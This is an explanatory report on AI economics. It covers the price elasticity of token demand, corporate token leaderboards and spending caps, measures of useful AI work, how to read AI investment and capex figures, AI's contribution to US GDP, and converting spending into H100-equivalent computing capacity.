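When prices fall, total spending rises only if the price elasticity of demand is below −1. Economists associate this case with William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand for tokens. Several companies often host the same open-source model on OpenRouter at different prices, so the researchers could compare each company's daily token sales while the model's quality stayed constant. Their preferred estimate, from 32,539 observations, was −1.11 with a standard error of 0.22, which is not statistically distinguishable from −1.

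The estimate is also an upper limit on the whole market's short-run response. When one host cuts its price, much of its new business is tokens that customers would otherwise have bought from other hosts. OpenRouter's own software also steers requests toward cheaper hosts, so some of the response involves no human decision. Demirer and colleagues therefore read their result as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run. They leave open a long-run effect, since a firm may need a year to decide what to do with cheaper AI.

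Yet total spending has clearly gone up. *How token economics will change opex*, a brief from the consulting firm Bain, says the cost of tokens fell by half between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption "grew by 4.5 times". Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, gives the same increase as 450%, which would mean 5.5 times as many tokens. At half the price, spending would be 2.75 times what it was, or 2.25 times if Bain meant 4.5 times as many tokens.

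Such figures do not measure elasticity, because models also improved and agents spread that year, and both would have raised demand at constant prices. Attributing all the growth to price would imply an elasticity beyond −2. With an elasticity of −1.11, halving the price would have roughly doubled consumption, and other causes would account for another doubling or more.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, makes a looser version of the same argument. Rogelberg quotes him describing the AI market as "Jevons paradox in action". As support, the article cites a fall of more than 90% in token prices since 2023 and a doubling of spending since late 2025. The two periods start at different dates, so the figures can't be used to calculate an elasticity.

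Bain also reports that the effective cost of a task is "often staying flat", because companies upgrade to each new model and agents use more tokens per query. Together with Bain's other figures, this allows a rough estimate of how much of the growth in tokens came from more tasks. If the price per token halved and the cost per task didn't change, each task must have used twice as many tokens. A 4.5-fold increase in consumption would then mean about 2.25 times as many tasks. The estimate depends on Bain's impression of flat costs, which comes from its work with clients, but it suggests that more tasks accounted for about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

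When token prices fall, consumption may rise partly because developers use more tokens to do the same amount of work. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models token demand as depending on the number of developers and the tokens they use per unit of output, and lets tokens per unit of output respond to price. When tokens are cheap, a developer may ask a model to check its answer three times or send it a whole file instead of the relevant page. This raises consumption, but output may improve only slightly or not at all.

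### Token leaderboards and spending caps

In early 2026 several technology companies gave employees a reason to use tokens whether or not their work required it. At Meta, an employee built an internal leaderboard nicknamed "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude. It tracked token use by more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". The news site The Information revealed the leaderboard that April, and *The Pulse*, by the software newsletter writer Gergely, followed up with accounts from engineers at the company.

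Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 23.6 million tokens, or roughly 18 million English words, per person per day. Engineers told Gergely that many colleagues ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens "for little to no outcome", and that the people at the top of the company's token leaderboard produced throwaway work. Meta took the leaderboard down within days of the report.

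The cost of Meta's tokens depends heavily on what kind they are. Gergely put the 30-day bill at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or $15 per million tokens. At Opus 4.7 prices, Meta would pay that average only if half of its tokens were output, which is unlikely for agents that spend most of their tokens rereading input. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) estimates that Meta was spending at least $50,000 a year per employee at list price, on 70 trillion tokens a month. That is about $5 per million tokens, which would put the 30-day bill nearer $300 million before any discount.

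Employees elsewhere padded their counts out of fear as much as ambition. An engineer at Microsoft told Gergely that, to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI", they asked AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it prototype features they never meant to build. Salesforce, which publicly dismisses token consumption as a vanity metric, gave staff a desktop widget showing that they were expected to spend at least $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another. Some employees looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.

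*‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon staff ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching anyway. A measure can thus become a target, and be subject to Goodhart's law, without anyone officially making it one. According to *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026), Amazon later dropped the leaderboard, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

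Companies then began to limit spending. Uber used up its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months and set a cap of $1,500 per employee per month, with exceptions on request. Huang and colleagues talked with more than 50 corporate customers and found that most had a cap, but the amounts varied widely. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month and a drug company $500, while Workday and Stripe allowed about $2,000. Some firms also switched their default to a cheaper model.

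Caps distort token counts as well. Some power users at the aerospace manufacturer reached their $250 cap in four days. At companies whose Microsoft subscription includes a free chatbot, employees learned to draft their ideas in it and save their metered tokens for Claude or Codex. The company's budget didn't track that drafting, so the recorded token count fell by more than their use of AI did.

Nobody has measured how much of the world's token growth was padding, but usage and revenue figures put some limits on it. Meta's 2 trillion tokens a day equaled about 7% of what Google's outside developers used in May 2026. Huang and colleagues estimate that Meta accounts for 3–5% of Anthropic's business, so even if every token Meta bought had been wasted, most of Anthropic's growth would have come from elsewhere. They conclude that the headlines were overblown and that the waste came from poor incentives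 at a few firms. Their company sells forecasts of AI revenue to investors, so they may have an interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with the quick growth in Google's developer traffic after the caps came in.

Average use per employee is a poor guide to typical use, because AI use varies widely between firms and between employees. Among customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, firms at the 99th percentile spent almost $90,000 a year per employee on AI, while the median firm spent $136. Within companies, Bain says early data suggest that the top 5% of users often consume more tokens than everyone else combined. A leaderboard that leads a few hundred people to use more AI can therefore double a company's token count while most of its staff work as they did before.

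Some people defend leaderboards as a way to encourage experimentation. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, called Amazon's practice unhealthy but also told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), written for the software research program DORA, reports that about 30% of developers trust AI output only a little or not at all. A low-stakes leaderboard may persuade some of them to experiment, and it shows managers who has found good ways to use the tools. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive", but he was describing only one engineer and wanted to see more such use.

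One longtime Meta engineer suspected that the company also wanted more AI use because it leaves more records of real work, which Meta could use to train its next coding model. If so, some of the "wasted" tokens were an expensive way to produce training data.

Shopify offers the best evidence in favor of leaderboards. It started one in 2025, when coding tools were weaker and many developers had barely tried them, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the heaviest users what they were building. Shopify later renamed the board a usage dashboard to discourage competition and added an automatic cutoff for runaway agents, which also exposed bugs in its systems. Nobody has compared similar companies with and without leaderboards, so the only evidence of a benefit is testimony. Conaway thinks leaderboards do more harm than good, especially when companies score individuals rather than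 teams. Usage data may reveal new uses in the first months after a company sets a target, and later mostly show how well employees have learned to meet it.

Thawar told Gergely that it was more interesting to ask who spent the most per token than who spent the most overall. Developers with a high cost per token turned out to be doing in-depth work.

### Better units than the raw count

**Weighting tokens by price** counts expensive tokens for more than cheap ones. At Opus 4.7 prices, a cached token counts a tenth as much as a new input token, and an output token counts five times as much. The 20-step agent's 580,000 input tokens are then equivalent to about 101,000 new ones. The prices must stay fixed from one period to the next, as in inflation-adjusted GDP, or a price cut will look like a drop in use.

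The calculation requires token counts broken down by model and by type, plus a single price list. Companies have these in their own billing records, but outsiders mostly don't. OpenRouter's public data omit cached tokens, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* points out that nobody knows the average size of the models serving current demand.

Prices are also an imperfect guide to value. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, so if tokens were weighted by price, a firm that switched would appear to cut its AI use by 87%. According to Bain, AT&T said it cut costs by 90% and tripled its throughput after it began sending routine work to small specialized models. Its price-weighted use of AI would probably have fallen even though it was getting more done.

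Wong, Das and Dhami (2026), in *The Token Efficiency Index*, used only usage records to score 39 organizations, many of them single developers, on how well they reused cached tokens and how seldom they chose expensive models. The score can show where a firm might save money, but not whether its spending produced anything useful, because the records don't measure output. A firm could score well by having a cheap model repeatedly reread a file it doesn't need. The score also penalizes a firm for choosing a strong model, even when the task needs one.

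The **cost per completed task** is everything spent on a type of task, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking, divided by the number of results that someone accepted. With cost per attempt *c*, checking cost *r* and success rate *s*, it equals (*c* + *r*) ÷ *s*. For example, if a model costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and each check costs $3 of someone's time, a completed task costs $6.80. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time lowers that to $5, although its tokens cost more.

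Checking whether more tokens mean more work done takes a log of tasks, a rule for what counts as accepted, and a record of failures and of reviewers' time. Software teams already have much of this, since they record which changes they accept and which they later redo. Conaway recommends cost per accepted change together with the rate of rework. The rework rate matters because a team under pressure could otherwise lower its cost per change by accepting bad code. The team could also lower that cost by splitting one change into five. Results from different companies are comparable only if their tasks are of similar size.

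**Tokens per human workday of work** accounts for differences in task size. To measure it, an evaluator runs an AI system on tasks that skilled people have done under timed conditions, then divides all the tokens used, including those spent on failures, by the time people took to do the tasks the system completed successfully. If an agent uses 6 million tokens on a job that takes a person four hours, and always succeeds, the rate is 12 million tokens per eight-hour workday.

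Even an invented rate like that one allows a sanity check. At 12 million tokens a workday, Meta's 60.2 trillion tokens would equal 5 million workdays, in a month when its staff worked about 1.8 million. The engineers' accounts of throwaway projects make it hard to believe that AI did nearly three times as much work as all of Meta's employees. Either a large share of the tokens produced nothing, or doing a day's work at Meta takes far more than 12 million tokens.

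A real rate requires human timings on tasks that resemble the work in question, a fair test of success, and complete token logs from the same system people use. A day of AI work also doesn't always add a day of output to a company. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, described by Rogelberg, 42% said regular use of AI saved them about a day a week, but half of respondents said they weren't putting the saved time into other strategic projects.

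The rate also goes out of date quickly. On FrontierMath, the number of output tokens used to reach the same score fell 8.6-fold in eight months. A forecaster who still used the April 2025 rate in December would have underestimated the work done with a given number of tokens by the same factor.

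## How to read an AI investment figure

Published totals for AI investment in 2025 include $345 billion and $582 billion, and those for 2026 range from $720 billion to $957 billion. These totals count different money, so they could all be correct. Before using one, a reader should check whose money it includes and whether that money has been spent yet.

### Five kinds of investment figure

Hyperscaler capex figures come from the companies' quarterly accounts, so they are fairly dependable, but they include equipment unrelated to AI.

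Corporate investment means deals involving AI companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total for 2025 at $581.7 billion, up 130% from 2024. Of that, $344.7 billion was private investment, meaning funding rounds for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Another $214 billion was mergers and acquisitions, in which the buyer mostly pays the previous owners, so more than a third of the total may not have funded any new AI work.

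The total also excludes capex, companies' internal research, public funding and the big listed technology companies, according to Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), which republishes the series. A single large deal can cause a spike. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round equals 12% of all private AI investment in 2025. Our World in Data converts the figures to 2021 dollars, so combining its figures for some years with Stanford's for others will give the wrong growth.

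Deal totals are a particularly poor way to compare countries because they leave out companies' capital spending and government funding. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. But Alibaba's capex alone was $17 billion that year, and Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

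Market research firms publish broader totals of "AI spending". These add up what customers pay for AI hardware, software and services, and sometimes for phones and laptops with AI chips. The totals combine spending on data centers, which are built to last for decades, with spending on monthly chatbot subscriptions.

Pledges announce investment planned over several years. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced the Stargate data-center venture, which planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. Even the upper figure averages only about $100 billion a year.

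The national accounts, the statistics behind gross domestic product (GDP), record investment by every business in a country. The US accounts leave out the large sums that American companies spend on building abroad. Microsoft, for example, said only that "more than half" of its $80 billion investment for fiscal 2025 would go to the United States. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has no category for AI, so economists must estimate AI investment from categories such as computers and software.

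### Counting the same money twice

Suppose investors put $10 billion into an AI lab, a company that develops models. The lab uses the money to rent computing capacity from a cloud company, which builds a $10 billion data center to provide that capacity.

| What happens | Figures that include the $10 billion |
|---|---|
| The cloud company announces the data center | Pledges |
| Investors fund the lab | Corporate investment |
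| The cloud company buys chips and buildings | Hyperscaler capex; national accounts |
| The lab pays its cloud bill | Market-research totals |

Anyone who added up the five figures would report $50 billion of AI investment for one $10 billion data center.

AI investment figures can overlap because the same money can pass between several companies. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a Bank of Italy study, that Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its own cloud. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle to supply capacity for Stargate. Adding that contract to the Stargate pledge would count some of the money twice, and adding Oracle's capital spending would count some of it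 a third time.

### What the capex totals cover

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that four US companies spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. In their public guidance, the companies forecast $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year.

| Company | Spent in Q3 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
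| Amazon | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Google | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $140bn or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210bn | roughly $640bn | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

The research firm TrendForce has a higher figure because it includes more companies. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, TrendForce expects nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. The nine are the big four US companies, Oracle, and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. If the big four spend what they have announced, $217 billion to $237 billion remains for the other five. That seems like a lot, given that Alibaba spent $17 billion in 2025. TrendForce may expect the big four to exceed their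 guidance, or it may count leases that the guidance leaves out.

TrendForce also expects faster growth in 2027, at 60%, up from its earlier forecast of 50%. Fitzgerald thinks the four US companies will probably reach a trillion dollars, which would be growth of about 37%.

Totals can differ even for past years. Carpinelli and colleagues give $245 billion for eight technology companies in 2024, while Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for only four of those eight. One reason is that Carpinelli and colleagues used fiscal years. Microsoft's fiscal 2024 ended in June, so their total leaves out what Microsoft spent in the second half of calendar 2024, when it was spending faster.

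A total can also appear to fall because one company has yet to report. Poleg's *Hyperscaler capital expenditure, quarterly* avoids this by adding a quarter to the chart only after all five companies in the series have filed their accounts.

### Cash, leases and purchase commitments

Capex guidance and reported capex may follow different definitions. By the end of September the four companies had spent over $515 billion, including $132 billion by Google and $86 billion by Meta. Microsoft's guidance implies that it had spent up to $120 billion, which leaves at least $177 billion for Amazon. If Amazon's total for the year matched its guidance of $220 billion, it would spend at most $43 billion in the fourth quarter, little more than half of what it spent in the third.

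Amazon is very unlikely to be planning such a cut, since it expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. More likely, its guidance covers only cash capex, while Fitzgerald's total also includes finance leases. A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat as a purchase on credit, so the company records the whole asset when the lease begins and pays for it over several years. If Amazon spends only as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the four companies will finish 2026 above $750 billion on Fitzgerald's measure, even if each one keeps to its guidance.

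Ordinary rentals don't count as capex on either measure. Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that hyperscalers are leasing more of their data-center capacity, so capex could increasingly understate how much infrastructure they are adding. Meta, for example, is funding 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease starting in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are providing the remaining $33 billion or so.

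Purchase commitments are contracts to buy things in the future. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from the company's quarterly filing, that Alphabet had $924.4 billion of them at the end of September. That is more than four times what Google expects to spend on capex in 2026, but the contracts stretch past 2031 and include electricity and video rights. The servers Google has ordered will count as capex when they are delivered, so adding the commitments to expected capex would count those servers twice.

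Alphabet also listed $130.5 billion of leases that have not started and $98.5 billion of guarantees on other companies' data centers and power equipment. Alphabet pays under a guarantee only if another company fails to pay, so the $98.5 billion is a risk rather than planned spending.

### How much of the capex is for AI

Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion investment in the third quarter, or 65%. Much of the rest goes to warehouses and delivery. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. But that total includes everything Amazon has built up over the years, and servers and networking equipment are certainly a larger share of its current spending.

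Cloud companies' capital spending also supports services other than AI. Google says the "vast majority" of its capex goes to technical infrastructure, with about 65% of that going to servers and networking and the rest to data centers. This infrastructure also serves search and YouTube. Carpinelli and colleagues note that cloud companies don't report AI revenue separately, and think conventional services such as web hosting probably still bring in most cloud revenue.

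Capex is better evidence of how fast AI investment is growing than of how large it is, because nothing else these companies do would explain an 84% rise in one year. To estimate how much of it goes to AI, an analyst can project what the companies would have spent without the AI boom and subtract that from their actual spending. Epoch AI uses this method on US data, extending the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment as a share of GDP and attributing everything above the trend to AI. Soto and colleagues caution that such estimates get less reliable each year, as other changes in the economy affect the trend.

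### When guidance goes down

A company may lower its investment guidance because of supply delays rather than weaker demand. In October, Microsoft cut its spending guidance for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that finance chief Amy Hood attributed the lower spending to delays in capacity that other companies were supplying. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood said. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud service Azure had grown 48%, which is consistent with her explanation.

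A delay of this kind moves spending from one period to the next and is better evidence about construction than about customers. A loss of confidence would more likely show up as lower guidance for the following year, canceled leases or smaller purchase commitments. In October, the companies that commented on 2027 said they expected to spend more.

An increase in investment can reflect higher prices rather than more equipment. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that US prices for computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% annual rate that quarter.

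### How AI investment enters GDP

GDP is the value of what a country produces. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because the other terms in the formula, such as investment, include goods made abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of installing a rack of 72 advanced AI chips at about $4.5 million, two-thirds of it for the server equipment. If a US company imports that equipment and buys everything else at home, investment rises by $4.5 million, imports rise by $3 million and GDP rises by $1.5 million.

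Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make most of them, and the servers that contain them come largely from Mexico and Vietnam. *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (Axios, 2026) cites research by the economist Michael Waugh showing that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Fortune (2026) adds that these imports had grown 73% since 2023, while all other imports had grown 3%.

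Imported AI equipment is subtracted from GDP as an import, but it is also added as investment, or as inventories if it is still in a warehouse. The two entries roughly cancel out, so importing chips does not make the economy smaller. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites analysts who calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026. The Russian newspaper concludes that AI investment is holding growth back, but this overlooks the matching addition.

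A category's contribution to GDP growth is approximately its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. Technology investment is about 4% of US GDP. It grew at a 36% annual rate in the first quarter of 2025, so it contributed roughly 0.04 × 36, or 1.4 percentage points, before imports are subtracted.

### Why estimates of the contribution differ

In an often-quoted estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) found that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Other estimates for 2025 and early 2026 range from 0.1 to 1.2 points.

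| Estimate | Period | Before subtracting imports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinton and Patro | Q1–Q3 2025 | about 1 point | |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q1 2025 | over 1 | almost 0.3 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q2 2025 | | 0.6 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q3 2025 | | 0.2 |
| Soto and colleagues | Q4 2025 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Soto and colleagues | Q1 2026 | about 1.2 | 0.73 |

Imports account for most of the spread. They also make the net figure vary from quarter to quarter, because companies may import servers in one quarter and install them in the next. According to Kommersant, some imports in the third quarter of 2026 came early because buyers wanted to avoid a tariff due in December. A single quarter's net contribution is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

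An investment figure also depends on which categories it includes. According to the Richmond Fed, the St. Louis economists count information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-center construction. Soto and colleagues leave out research and development but include power facilities, some of which serve ordinary factories. Both count all software, including software unrelated to AI. Knightley, of the bank ING, considers some analysts' definition of technology investment too broad. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) shows that official definitions of AI also vary.

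Subtracting the right amount of imports is hard because the trade figures don't separate a server for a data center from a laptop for a student. Soto and colleagues subtract only a share of computer imports from AI investment, equal to the share of capital goods in combined imports of capital and consumer goods. If capital goods made up $60 of every $100 of those combined imports, they would subtract 60% of computer imports. This correction is rough, since the mix of servers and laptops may differ from the overall mix of capital and consumer goods.

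Goldman Sachs analysts used company revenues to estimate that AI had added $160 billion to US GDP since 2022, or about 0.3 points a year, and that official statistics had captured only $45 billion of this, or 0.1 points a year (Fortune, 2025). Such a gap could arise if the statistics miss income that US companies earn on hardware made abroad. When a Taiwanese factory makes a chip that Nvidia designed, the profit from the design should count as US output, but Carpinelli and colleagues suspect that some of it is left out.

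Estimates given as a share of growth are even harder to interpret. The economist Jason Furman said that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in US demand in the first half of 2025. That figure does not subtract imports, and it is large partly because the economy grew so little, with GDP shrinking in the first quarter. A contribution of one percentage point would be two-thirds of 1.5% growth but less than a quarter of 4.3% growth.

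These calculations also don't show how much the economy would have grown without AI. Baker argues that the boom takes construction workers and other resources away from other projects, and notes that investment in buildings other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. Some of that building would presumably have gone ahead without the data centers.

Gross and net figures for AI investment diverged in the third quarter of 2026. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that, in the first official estimate, investment in computers grew at a 37.4% annual rate and investment in software at 9.6%. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) then raised the estimate of overall growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. The revision also raised AI-related investment and imports, and Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures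 and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that their contributions were about equal in size. Net of imports, the equipment and software therefore added almost nothing to that quarter's growth, though this comparison leaves out data-center construction, which uses much more domestic labor.

### What the national accounts miss

GDP captures investment better than any other part of AI. A person's payment for a chatbot counts as consumption, while free use adds nothing to GDP directly. When a car manufacturer pays for the same chatbot, the chatbot is an intermediate product, like the flour in bread, and adds to GDP only if the company produces more or better cars.

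In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) give two further reasons why the accounts show so little. AI activity is spread across dozens of industry categories, including cloud computing, software publishing and professional services. AI also improves faster than statisticians' methods can handle. Statisticians adjust prices for quality to measure real output, and they consider a quality-adjusted fall of 20–30% a year extreme. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls 94% a year, or about 16-fold.

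They built their own measure from the electricity that data centers use:

1. They converted US data centers' electricity use into hours of work by each type of AI chip.
2. They multiplied those hours by the chips' rental prices, which gives $219 billion of computing for 2025, up 142% from 2024.
3. They assumed that half of it went to running models and half to research and training, since almost no data exist on the split.
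4. They adjusted each half for quality. For running models, they used the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance.

By this measure, AI production grew more than 2,000% in 2025. Subtracting inputs such as electricity and labor and adding the margin companies earn on AI services gives an "AI GDP" of about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

The $219 billion is the rental value of the computing used during the year. The chips' owners need that rent to recover what they paid, so adding it to capex would also count the same money twice. The figure has one advantage over revenue figures: it includes the computing behind free chatbots.

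Korinek, who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey calculate that US growth in 2025 would have been four percentage points higher if all the quality gains had passed into final goods and services. They call this an upper bound and do not claim that GDP is badly wrong today. Firms often use a powerful model for a simple task, and a higher benchmark score may be worth little to them.

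The estimate of output growth depends largely on the quality adjustment. Spending on running models grew 2.4-fold in 2025, which implies 39-fold growth in output if prices fell 16-fold. If prices fell between 5-fold and 50-fold, the range suggested earlier, output would have grown between 12-fold and 121-fold.

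## How much computing capacity the investment buys

A company that doubles its capital spending doesn't necessarily install twice as many chips, and twice as many chips can provide much more than twice the computing capacity. To convert dollars into capacity, an analyst has to know how much of the money goes to chips, what they cost including installation, how fast they are and when they start running.

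The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* defines it by how many operations a chip can perform per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that AI models now widely use. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

### From dollars to chips

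Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on AI data centers. A rough conversion takes four steps:

1. Subtract land, buildings and power equipment. If the company divides its money as Google does, about 65% goes to servers and networking, or $6.5 billion.
2. Divide by the price of installed servers. Carpinelli and colleagues' estimate for a rack of 72 advanced chips implies about $3 million of server equipment, so the money buys about 2,170 racks, or 156,000 chips.
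3. Convert the chips to a common unit. Nvidia's GB200 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, which gives 390,000 H100-equivalents.
4. Allow for the delay before the chips run.

The estimated cost of an actual data center implies less capacity per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, including buildings. At that rate of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, $10 billion would buy only 200,000. A capex figure alone therefore supports only a range of about 200,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents per $10 billion.

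Much of that range comes from the price and type of chip. A 72-chip Nvidia GB200 rack costs an estimated $2.6 million, and Apple reportedly paid as much as $4 million per rack for the newer GB300. Google and Amazon also use chips they designed themselves, which cost them far less. In Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on GB200s bought 1.76 times as much computing as a dollar spent on H100s, compared with 4.4 times as much for Amazon's Trainium2 and 5.9 times as much for Google's TPU v6e. A billion dollars of Google's capex may therefore add much more capacity than a billion of Microsoft's, depending on which chips each company buys.

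Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investor's newsletter, warns that "a GPU order is not a cluster" and lists power, land, cooling and permits among the current causes of delay. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running, assuming that chips take one quarter to go into service. A one-quarter delay affects a fifth of the total because sales are growing quickly. When quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of everything sold so far. A two-quarter delay would leave fewer than 13 million running.

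### Why spending can rise without more computing

According to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), TrendForce raised its forecast of 2027 capex growth at the nine largest cloud providers from 50% to 60%, mainly because it expected servers to cost more, shortages were pushing up component prices, and some suppliers wanted payment in advance. The extra ten percentage points come to about $96 billion on a 2026 base of $957 billion, and little or none of that would buy additional computing capacity.

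Higher server prices permanently reduce the computing capacity a dollar buys, while prepayments only shift spending to an earlier year. With a prepayment, capex looks high in the year of payment and low in the year of delivery relative to the chips that arrive.

TrendForce also expects the value of AI servers made in 2027 to rise by more than 90%, to nearly $920 billion, compared with 60% growth in capex. Either servers will take a larger share of the nine companies' budgets, or other buyers' purchases will grow faster than theirs. An analyst who applied the capex growth rate to server purchases would miss the faster growth in servers.

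Some price increases pay for improvements that aren't counted in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H200 performs as many operations per second as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of fast memory instead of 80, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that this could have added about $4,000 to its price. Measured in H100-equivalents, the buyer of an H200 paid more for the same capacity. But the extra memory lets the chip serve more users, as the measurements of newer racks below show.

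### How analysts count the chips

No chipmaker regularly publishes how many AI chips it has sold, so analysts infer the numbers, mostly from revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported data-center computing revenue, which rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. It subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models based on what executives said on earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price.

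Prices are the least reliable part of this method. Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers, and a complete eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than the chips in it. Epoch AI puts the GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000 per chip and the GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000. If the true price is 10% above the assumed one, the method overstates the number of chips sold by 10%. This kind of error occurs when hardware prices rise and the analyst is slow to update the assumed price.

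Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a partial check on Epoch AI's model. Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, for a total of $100 billion, and 6 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell. Both figures exclude China. The Blackwell figure counts each chip as two because the package contains two pieces of silicon, so the total on the usual definition was 3 million. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, which is reasonably good for a figure based on earnings calls and press reports. The Hopper estimate is too high, so the two errors partly offset each other.

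Other chips require other methods. The estimate for Google's TPUs combines the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design the chips and arranges their manufacture, with the estimated cost of making each chip. For Huawei's chips, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts.

### How fast capacity is growing

Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Meanwhile, Google's supply was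 speeding up. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in computing power from one fiscal quarter to the next, to 2 million H100-equivalents, while the number of chips rose by about 65%.

The 2.5-fold rate is for sales of new chips, and the installed total can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI estimated that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, when it was tiny. As the total gets larger, its growth rate moves toward that of quarterly sales.

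Spending offers a rough check on the 2.5-fold estimate. If the chips' share of capex stays constant, then:

growth in capacity bought = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

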